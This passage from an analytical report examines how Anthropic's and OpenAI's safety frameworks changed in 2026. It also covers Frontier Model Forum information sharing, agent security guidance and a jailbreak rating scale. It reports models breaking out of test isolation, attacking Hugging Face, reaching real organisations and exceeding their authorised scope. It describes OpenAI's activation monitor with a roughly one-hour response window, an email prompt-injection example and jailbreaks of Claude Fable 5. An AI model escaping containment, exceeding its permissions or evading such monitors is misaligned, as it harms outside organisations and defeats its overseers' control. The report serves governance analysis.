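- the ability to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, above all in AI.

Anthropic's earlier weapons thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the four new thresholds covers cyberattacks, the danger that caused most of the trouble later in the year.

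For the first threshold, Anthropic's own safeguards are close to those it recommends for the industry, and it expects to keep meeting that recommendation. The gap is widest for automated research, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state or the company's own staff up to the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is a set of projects: ambitious research on security, logs of all critical AI development work with AI systems checking them for problems, systematic tests of how its models behave, and an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. These projects would help, but Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to make that argument.

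Version 3.0 also has no equivalent of AI R&D-4, the old threshold for a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish and relied more on subjective judgement than it would like. As with the narrower security standard of May 2025, the company changed a requirement shortly before it might have applied. The immediate loss was probably small, because the new sabotage threshold covers much of the same danger and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which is roughly what the old threshold would have required.

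### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic does not treat the goals as firm commitments, but it grades its progress publicly and will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. The roadmap is meant to set deadlines for difficult work, which often needs help from teams with more urgent commercial priorities.

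On 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals: launching the planned security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were to start or write something, so meeting them does little to show whether the risk has fallen.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that add significant risk. While a system card describes a single model, a Risk Report must combine the threats, evidence of the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also disclose when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds only limited risk beyond that from competitors' models.

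If the case for going ahead depends partly on that comparison with competitors, the report must also cover what Anthropic knows about their models and safeguards, how that knowledge affected its decision, what the world gains if Anthropic continues, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Outsiders could dispute each part of this record, which makes it better than what the old policy's footnote on rivals would have produced.

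Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers and oversight bodies decide whether both conditions are met. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. They receive an almost complete copy of the report and publish their comments, which may include criticism of Anthropic's conduct. SaferAI had found no company that promised outside evaluators this kind of freedom.

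About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The promise to delay applies only to a model that reaches the threshold for automated research. Suppose Anthropic has built one but cannot yet show that it has contained the risk. What it must do depends on its competitors:

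- If there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.
- If a competitor is a month behind with weak protections, Anthropic has made no commitment to delay.

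Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, so the last case is less of a change than it appears. Version 3.0 makes a larger change to what Anthropic must do when the facts are unclear. It may now continue unless it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe, whereas under version 2.2 it had to stop unless it could justify an exception. Anthropic will often have neither kind of evidence because companies keep their unreleased models secret, and it expects to rely on its best judgement in many cases.

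The delay commitments also do not cover weapons. For a model that could help experts create a new pathogen, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, but it does not promise to delay if those protections prove inadequate.

A third commitment could bring companies' safeguards closer together. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it does not promise to delay a model to do so. The Forum had suggested a similar commitment in June 2025. If several companies made this promise, one company's improvement could spread to the others, unless it was expensive.

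### The dispute over the withdrawn pledge

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regarded flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. He still expected the policy, the roadmap and the reports to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

GovAI defended the change, with reservations. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also thought that the update could do more good than harm or the reverse, depending on how Anthropic applied it and how other companies reacted.

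GovAI's argument is strong if Anthropic would have broken the pledge anyway. A broken promise would have damaged trust in every framework, and the company gave warning before any model triggered the pledge. But the pledge was meant for times when competition made it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it because of a situation that, by its own account, had not arisen. Nobody can now find out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, or whether a pause by one leading developer would have persuaded others to follow. Any other company that believes it is more careful than its competitors could also use Anthropic's argument.

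### What versions 3.1 to 3.4 changed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Two revisions dealt mainly with the threshold for automated research, which now matters more because it determines when Anthropic must delay and when it needs an outside reviewer.

For this threshold, version 3.0 kept the old AI R&D-5 test of two years of progress in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress, which is harder to double because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

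Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach the threshold. In the first, the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, overall AI progress runs at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. For this second route, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change, and likely that progress will accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each ordinarily triple every year, a ninefold increase in total. At twice that rate, two years' progress happens in one year, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

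Under version 3.4, Anthropic would also not consider the threshold reached if AI doubled the rate of progress only by preventing a slowdown, unless its models could also replace the whole research staff. For example, progress might slow to a threefold increase a year without AI tools but stay at ninefold with them. This counts as doubling because two years of threefold growth produce a ninefold increase. Anthropic argues that a steady trend in these conditions would probably continue rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The definition is coherent, but it means Anthropic could depend heavily on its models for research without triggering either the delay or the compulsory review. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

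Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons. A model now meets it if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would have to recruit with only 2023's AI models. This is harder to reach than "significantly help". But the weapon now needs to be only as destructive as COVID-19, whereas version 3.0 required something far worse. OpenAI's Critical level in biology still refers to helping an expert, so the two companies' definitions now differ more on this point.

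The other changes concern who can check Anthropic's work:

- Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.
- Since version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction in a public report.
- Also since version 3.4, Anthropic has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

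The smaller readership weakens one protection, because Anthropic relies partly on its employees to object if the public version hides too much. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Overall, the revisions gave the Trust more power over the reports but did not change the conditions for delay. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, which it said had always been true. Version 3.4 was still the latest version in METR's *Published company policies* in November 2026.

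### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's framework more directly. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full danger. The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires a halt only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not rated the models involved Critical, so by its own reading it did more than the framework required. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the evidence already met the criteria for Critical. If he was right, the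 framework required at least what OpenAI did.

OpenAI had also not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. Version 2 requires safeguards before staff make large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. A framework that depends on ratings gives little protection when the company rates a model too low. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on how it had rated the model and whether a test counts as large-scale use.

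OpenAI announced on 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra. It paused work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slower development, which is broadly right. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI had only failed to rule out this level, and its framework, unlike Anthropic's old policy, does not say that this is enough to trigger the requirement, so the company acted earlier than it had to. It still did less than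 a confirmed rating would have required, since version 2 calls for a halt to all further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls.

OpenAI could answer that it specified the safeguards on the same day. It had to do so at short notice because version 2 of its framework did not specify them in advance, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025.

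### The August pauses and the promised rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. These measures clearly went beyond OpenAI's framework, which does not require the company to stop training models below the Critical level. The company said it needed a broader approach that would build on the framework.

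OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system. Programs inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a model could act for about an hour before anyone stopped it.

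OpenAI estimates that this system needs 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If those models accounted for 40 per cent of a company's computing, monitoring would add 8 per cent to the total. Constantin's figure of "a fifth of the machine" is therefore too high.

OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and it planned to involve outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. According to Constantin, OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, so that team would not carry out the rewrite.

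### The first Critical model

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received.

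The rating required stronger safeguards, both for further development and before release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and monitored its use for signs that someone had bypassed the safeguards. It planned to release the model to a limited group of users first and to restrict access to its cyber capabilities after that. The framework required adequate safeguards but let OpenAI choose them, so restricting access was one way to meet the requirement.

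Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reported that OpenAI believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI therefore relied on those safeguards, not on the 2025 clause that lets it lower them when a rival has weaker ones. Because version 2 had dropped the beta's fixed limit for releases, outsiders had to trust the company's judgement.

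A second release rated Critical followed on 5 November, when OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results explain both why OpenAI restricted access and why it released the model at all, since the people who maintain such software need to find the flaws before attackers do. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in its programme for advanced security work, which would make protection against misuse depend more on how carefully it vets them.

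### September's pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet despite the new isolation. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The framework came closer to requiring this pause than the one in August. It requires sufficient safeguards during development for any of those models at the Critical level, and the fact that a model had just got past its isolation was good evidence that the safeguards were insufficient.

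Reuters reported at the end of September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had also shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the decision as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

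Those standards may not come from the framework. Version 2 has no threshold for a model that exceeds its instructions. It does require OpenAI to show that safeguards still work if a High or Critical model can undermine them. That rule could apply here, but OpenAI has not said it was why it withheld the model. Based on the public evidence, the company did so at its own discretion. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer giving up a planned release for safety reasons.

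### A rewrite without a published text

News coverage through 4 December 2026 showed no sign that OpenAI had published the rewritten Preparedness Framework. Version 2, from April 2025, therefore appears to still be in force, and OpenAI has described its newer practices only in separate posts.

The most important of these practices is the safety case for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be as thorough as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI doubted that AI could reach that standard soon, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

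Version 2 mostly addresses what a model could do after release, or at the Critical level. A rule that applied to every frontier training run would extend it considerably, and would have covered the July test if OpenAI had also applied the rule to evaluations.

The November post describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier models now train without live internet access. Some of the wording is weaker than in version 2. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, but in November OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. If the rewritten framework contains the same phrase, the group will have lost part of its role.

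Outside scrutiny has increased. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same week, OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will assess whether models could work against their developers without the safeguards detecting it. OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord with the White House, not to its own framework.

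In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the actual programme was much narrower. Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such arrangements yet and that it expected to deepen its own. Her objection matters because technical access shows evaluators how a model behaves, but they may have to ask staff which tests the company decided not to run.

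### Similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

With similar evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their training, tightened the conditions for testing, and resumed within weeks. Neither pause in August followed from a fixed rule about incidents, since OpenAI's halt provision applies to models at the Critical level and Anthropic's delay provision to models that can automate research. Anthropic's pause was consistent with the sentence it had added in April about remaining free to pause. The companies probably acted alike because they had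 the same problem, and perhaps because of public pressure, more than because of anything in their frameworks.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and withheld a release. The comparison with Anthropic is limited, however, because OpenAI had also suffered a second isolation failure, and it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic would have done the same.

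The second version of Meta's framework is closer to those of the other large developers in the subjects it covers and the thresholds it sets. Anthropic's version 3 moved away from the others on halting, because it makes its main promise to delay depend on having a lead, which no other large developer does. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April, and xAI revised its own in June.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies now set very different requirements for a model like Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's cyber capabilities alone required safeguards during development, and would have required OpenAI to halt development if it had not specified any. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the same capabilities would cross none of the four thresholds. Anthropic would have to consider Astra under its threshold for misaligned models if its staff relied heavily on the model and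 gave it access to sensitive systems. It would then have to describe the risk in a report, but would not have to delay the model.

The two companies are closer in the kind of evidence they want. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" instead of a list of controls, OpenAI is working towards safety cases for training, and Google DeepMind has required safety cases for some releases since 2025. An argument is easier to adapt to a new danger than a list, but harder to compare across companies. Anthropic recognised this, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

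## March 2025 to December 2026: what the Forum's members share and rate in common

Several clauses in the companies' frameworks depend on what other companies are doing. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's promise to delay depends on whether a competitor is close behind. Companies keep much of this information secret, but since March 2025 the Forum's six members have had a formal way to exchange some of it.

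### The information-sharing agreement

Secure exchange of information about risks was one of the Forum's founding aims. It began on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and OpenAI published its reports on threats, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other members. Meanwhile, the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what they could exchange more regularly. By 28 March 2025, all six had signed a voluntary agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

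- weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including who might be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous behaviour.

Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. Members may, for example, improve their defences, design evaluations, create training data to close known safety gaps, and prepare for incidents. They may also use the information to revise their internal safety policies and governance frameworks, so a company that hears how a competitor's safeguards failed could change its own framework.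 But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes no duty to share any particular finding, so a company could keep an embarrassing weakness to itself.

Information about capabilities could matter most for the frameworks. Anthropic would have to delay a model able to automate AI research if it had clear evidence that it was ahead. A competitor could provide that evidence through the Forum, since autonomy is one of the listed examples. However, the competitor would gain from understating its progress, because Anthropic would then have to wait while the competitor caught up. Anthropic would need a way to check what the competitor told it, and the Forum has not published one.

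### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

The Forum did not report how many weaknesses members had shared, which companies had contributed them, or how quickly the others had acted. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six take part equally or whether one or two supply most of the information. Keeping the contents secret is reasonable, because a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but a count would reveal very little.

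The most promising result for convergence is a set of resources on dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus evades the immune system might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Two companies with the same capability threshold can still disagree about whether a model should answer it. The Frontier Model Forum says it used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practice for model outputs. If members ran the same questions through their models, they could measure how far their safeguards differ in practice, which nobody can do by comparing the texts of their frameworks.

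The Forum also plans to try the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May 2026. Half of the twelve companies with published frameworks, including xAI, are not members, nor are any of the Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments. A jailbreak that all members have fixed may still work on those companies' models.

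### Copying a model from its outputs

Most frameworks protect model weights from theft, but someone can reproduce part of a model's ability without stealing them. In distillation, a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) deals with people who do it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. The copy may be good at science or programming and have few of the original's safeguards.

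Distillation could also distort capability evaluations that use a moving baseline. Suppose someone released a good copy of Alder, the imagined model. A company that compared Alder with the tools available at the time, including the copy, would measure almost no uplift, so Alder would look less dangerous because its developer had failed to prevent the copying.

The Forum wanted to raise awareness of the problem and help the industry develop shared norms and effective safeguards without discouraging legitimate distillation. It did not ask its members to adopt any particular defence. It acknowledged that detection is hard because each technique it described also has harmless uses.

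In April, three members (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet) went further and announced plans to exchange information through the Forum about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from an American think tank. They intended to work together to detect and publicly report attempts to steal their proprietary information. Pooling information makes sense because someone who spreads requests across several services may not look suspicious to any one of them. But theft also costs the companies money, so their willingness to cooperate against it is weak evidence that they would cooperate on a safety measure that delayed their own products.

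### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argued that people often confuse three activities. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and participants both give and receive information. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition, and the law often requires it. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it, and the affected developer normally leads it.

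The Forum drew several recommendations from this distinction. Lawmakers should define reportable incidents precisely, with advice from the companies that will have to report them, because a vague definition produces inconsistent reports and too many of them. Reporting deadlines should not assume that a company already knows an incident's root cause. Whoever receives the reports needs staff and procedures to act on them. Telling other companies about a problem should not by itself create a legal duty to report it.

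The last recommendation has a sound basis, because a company might tell nobody about a near miss if describing it to five competitors meant having to notify a regulator. But governments may never hear about events below the legal threshold. Suppose a model escapes its isolated environment during a test and engineers shut it down before it harms anyone. California's definition of an incident might not cover this, so the Forum's members might all learn of the event and check their own systems while the state heard nothing. The Forum has been exploring ways to share information with governments, but this sharing would also be voluntary.

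The Forum's members would be subject to these reporting laws, so narrow definitions and longer deadlines would suit them whether or not they are good policy. A simple solution to the concern about root causes is to require a short notice first and a full analysis later. California allows 24 hours when lives are at risk, which is enough time for a short notice but clearly too little for a full analysis.

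### Agents and the incidents of summer 2026

The Forum published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for someone. The Forum was mainly concerned with attackers who manipulate someone else's agent. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email so that the agent reading it forwards private messages.

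An attack of this kind needs an agent that can reach private data, read material from untrusted sources, and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities prevents it. The user could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, limit which parts of the inbox it can search, or allow it to write only to approved addresses. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. The Forum suggested that denying an agent one of the three abilities may be worthwhile for higher-risk uses, but it did not make this a rule.

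The Forum was firmer about how to enforce limits. Classifiers that look for attacks will miss some of them, so it thought good security "should not rely on detection alone". Developers also need fixed limits that the model cannot change, such as an isolated environment, a restricted set of files and controls on network traffic. The Forum recommended that a person confirm irreversible or high-stakes actions, but it recognised that people may approve requests without reading them, and that nobody can review every output when many agents work in parallel.

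The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during badly configured tests. No outside attacker had manipulated those models. The Forum had noted that the same controls may help when an agent misinterprets a harmless request, and limits on network access are directly relevant to a test meant to stay isolated. The brief did not oblige the companies to use these controls.

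The Forum had no visible part in handling these incidents. By 10 September, its list of publications included no statement or brief about them, although it did include a 31 July brief on AI agents and biological tools. In 2026 slides with the same title as the May brief, from a workshop at the American standards agency NIST, the Forum had already stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

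Members may still have exchanged details privately. The agreement would have allowed this, because an agent that escapes a test reveals both a weakness and a capability of concern. Such an exchange could help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their testing conditions in similar ways, but each company may also have read what the other had published.

### Tests paid for by the AI Safety Fund

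The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum has managed since 2025, supports research by people outside the companies, a different kind of common resource. The fund made its first grants in April 2024. The Forum announced grants on AI and biology in June 2025 and more recipients in December.

By the end of 2025 the fund had allocated more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). One of the projects it funded was the Virology Capability Test, a safety evaluation for AI models. Results are easier to compare when several companies use the same outside test than when each designs its own, but each company still has to decide what score calls for action.

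The Forum has taken over the fund from the Meridian Institute, so the companies whose models the grants help to test now finance and govern the body that runs the fund. This does not mean that they have influenced any grant, but an independent manager gave researchers and the public better protection against such influence.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, a jailbreak led the American government to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, a model highly capable at hacking. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past Fable 5's safeguards. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the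 model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public altogether.

Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and the Forum's information-sharing agreement gives a jailbreak as its first example. It is not publicly known whether Amazon's researchers used that channel. Companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale meant to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

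The Forum released its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware compares it to CVSS, the established system for rating flaws in ordinary software. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two in the table measure how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use it.

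| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives the attacker nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can start an automated task with little effort |
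| Ease of discovery | Requires a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores for seriousness and likelihood add up to a final rating between low and critical, but the capability gain score sets a floor and a ceiling on that rating. Two invented jailbreaks show why addition alone would not work. The first is public, easy to use and broad, but it gives attackers only what they can already get from free tools. It scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on everything else, a total of 9. The second unlocks everything the model can do, but only for a rich and skilled attacker against one target. It scores 3 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, a total of 3. Addition alone would rank the first far above the second. The ceiling keeps the first jailbreak's rating down, and the floor presumably keeps the second from getting the lowest rating. Tom's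 Hardware does not give the totals that separate one rating from the next, so the final ratings for these examples are unknown.

Anthropic's draft works similarly, with four scores. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar" but had no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

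Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month, when no other tool could, would have received a higher rating. A jailbreak that did so today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The members' frameworks disagree about which baseline to use, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) had described the choice as an open question that might benefit from common practice. The jailbreak scale settles it for rating jailbreaks by using a moving baseline, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons use fixed ones. A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since engineers gain little by blocking something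 that attackers can do anyway. But it also brings back risk creep. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the rating of a jailbreak on the better-protected model may drop to 0, even though the model and the jailbreak are unchanged. The Forum warns that a jailbreak rated 0 can still be harmful and should be handled through ordinary security practices and company policies.

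The scale might not have resolved the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic and the government could have given the same jailbreak different scores for capability gain, because they might have disagreed about what other models could already do. But they would at least have known which score they disagreed about. A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, so the results would be more credible if someone else checked them.

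Kumari reports in *Explained* that the ratings are meant to help developers decide which weaknesses to fix first. Using them does not commit a company to any capability threshold or halt condition. If two companies each discovered a critical jailbreak, one could withdraw its model the same day while the other left its model available for three weeks, and both could be following their own frameworks. But with a common rating, the second company could not explain the difference by saying that its jailbreak was less serious.

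The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Even with a finished scale, the public could compare companies' decisions only if the companies published their ratings, and the information members exchange under the 2025 agreement is confidential.

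## June to December 2026: plans for a standards body with more authority

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed an institution with more power than the Forum. The Forum's guidance, information exchange and jailbreak scale do not oblige any member to hold back a model.

One reason for a standards body with more authority is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all written clauses into their frameworks that let them do less to manage risk when competitors do less. The main argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little alone. That argument would no longer hold if a body applied the same rule to every leading developer.

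Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* described both the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and a government intervention concerning OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as improvised. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) says the June order also covered Mythos 5. Companies cannot prepare for an order that arrives after release the way they can for a strict test whose rules they know in advance.

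### An agency, an industry body and an international forum

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the strictest proposal on 10 June. He wanted the government to stop dangerous models as it stops unsafe aircraft from taking off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Qualified third parties would have to test frontier models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

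Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), developers would test their own models, show how they had reduced the risks, publish their findings and answer to the agency. Anthropic said it was more confident about some parts than others. The four areas include cyberattacks, which none of the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy covers, so the company was asking the government to require something of every developer that Anthropic had not promised voluntarily. This fits its February argument that some safeguards make sense only if the whole industry adopts them.

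Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with a plan based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the new body's funding so that it could hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale tests. Its board would include representatives of open-source developers. Most board members would be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

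The body would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that the developers of those models would also be encouraged, but not required, to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

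Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, about 30 days before release. Hassabis, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before deployment in the American market. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Fortune (2026) described the plan as politically astute, because the Trump administration had repeatedly ruled out a licensing regime and might accept a body that was voluntary at first and somewhat separate from the government.

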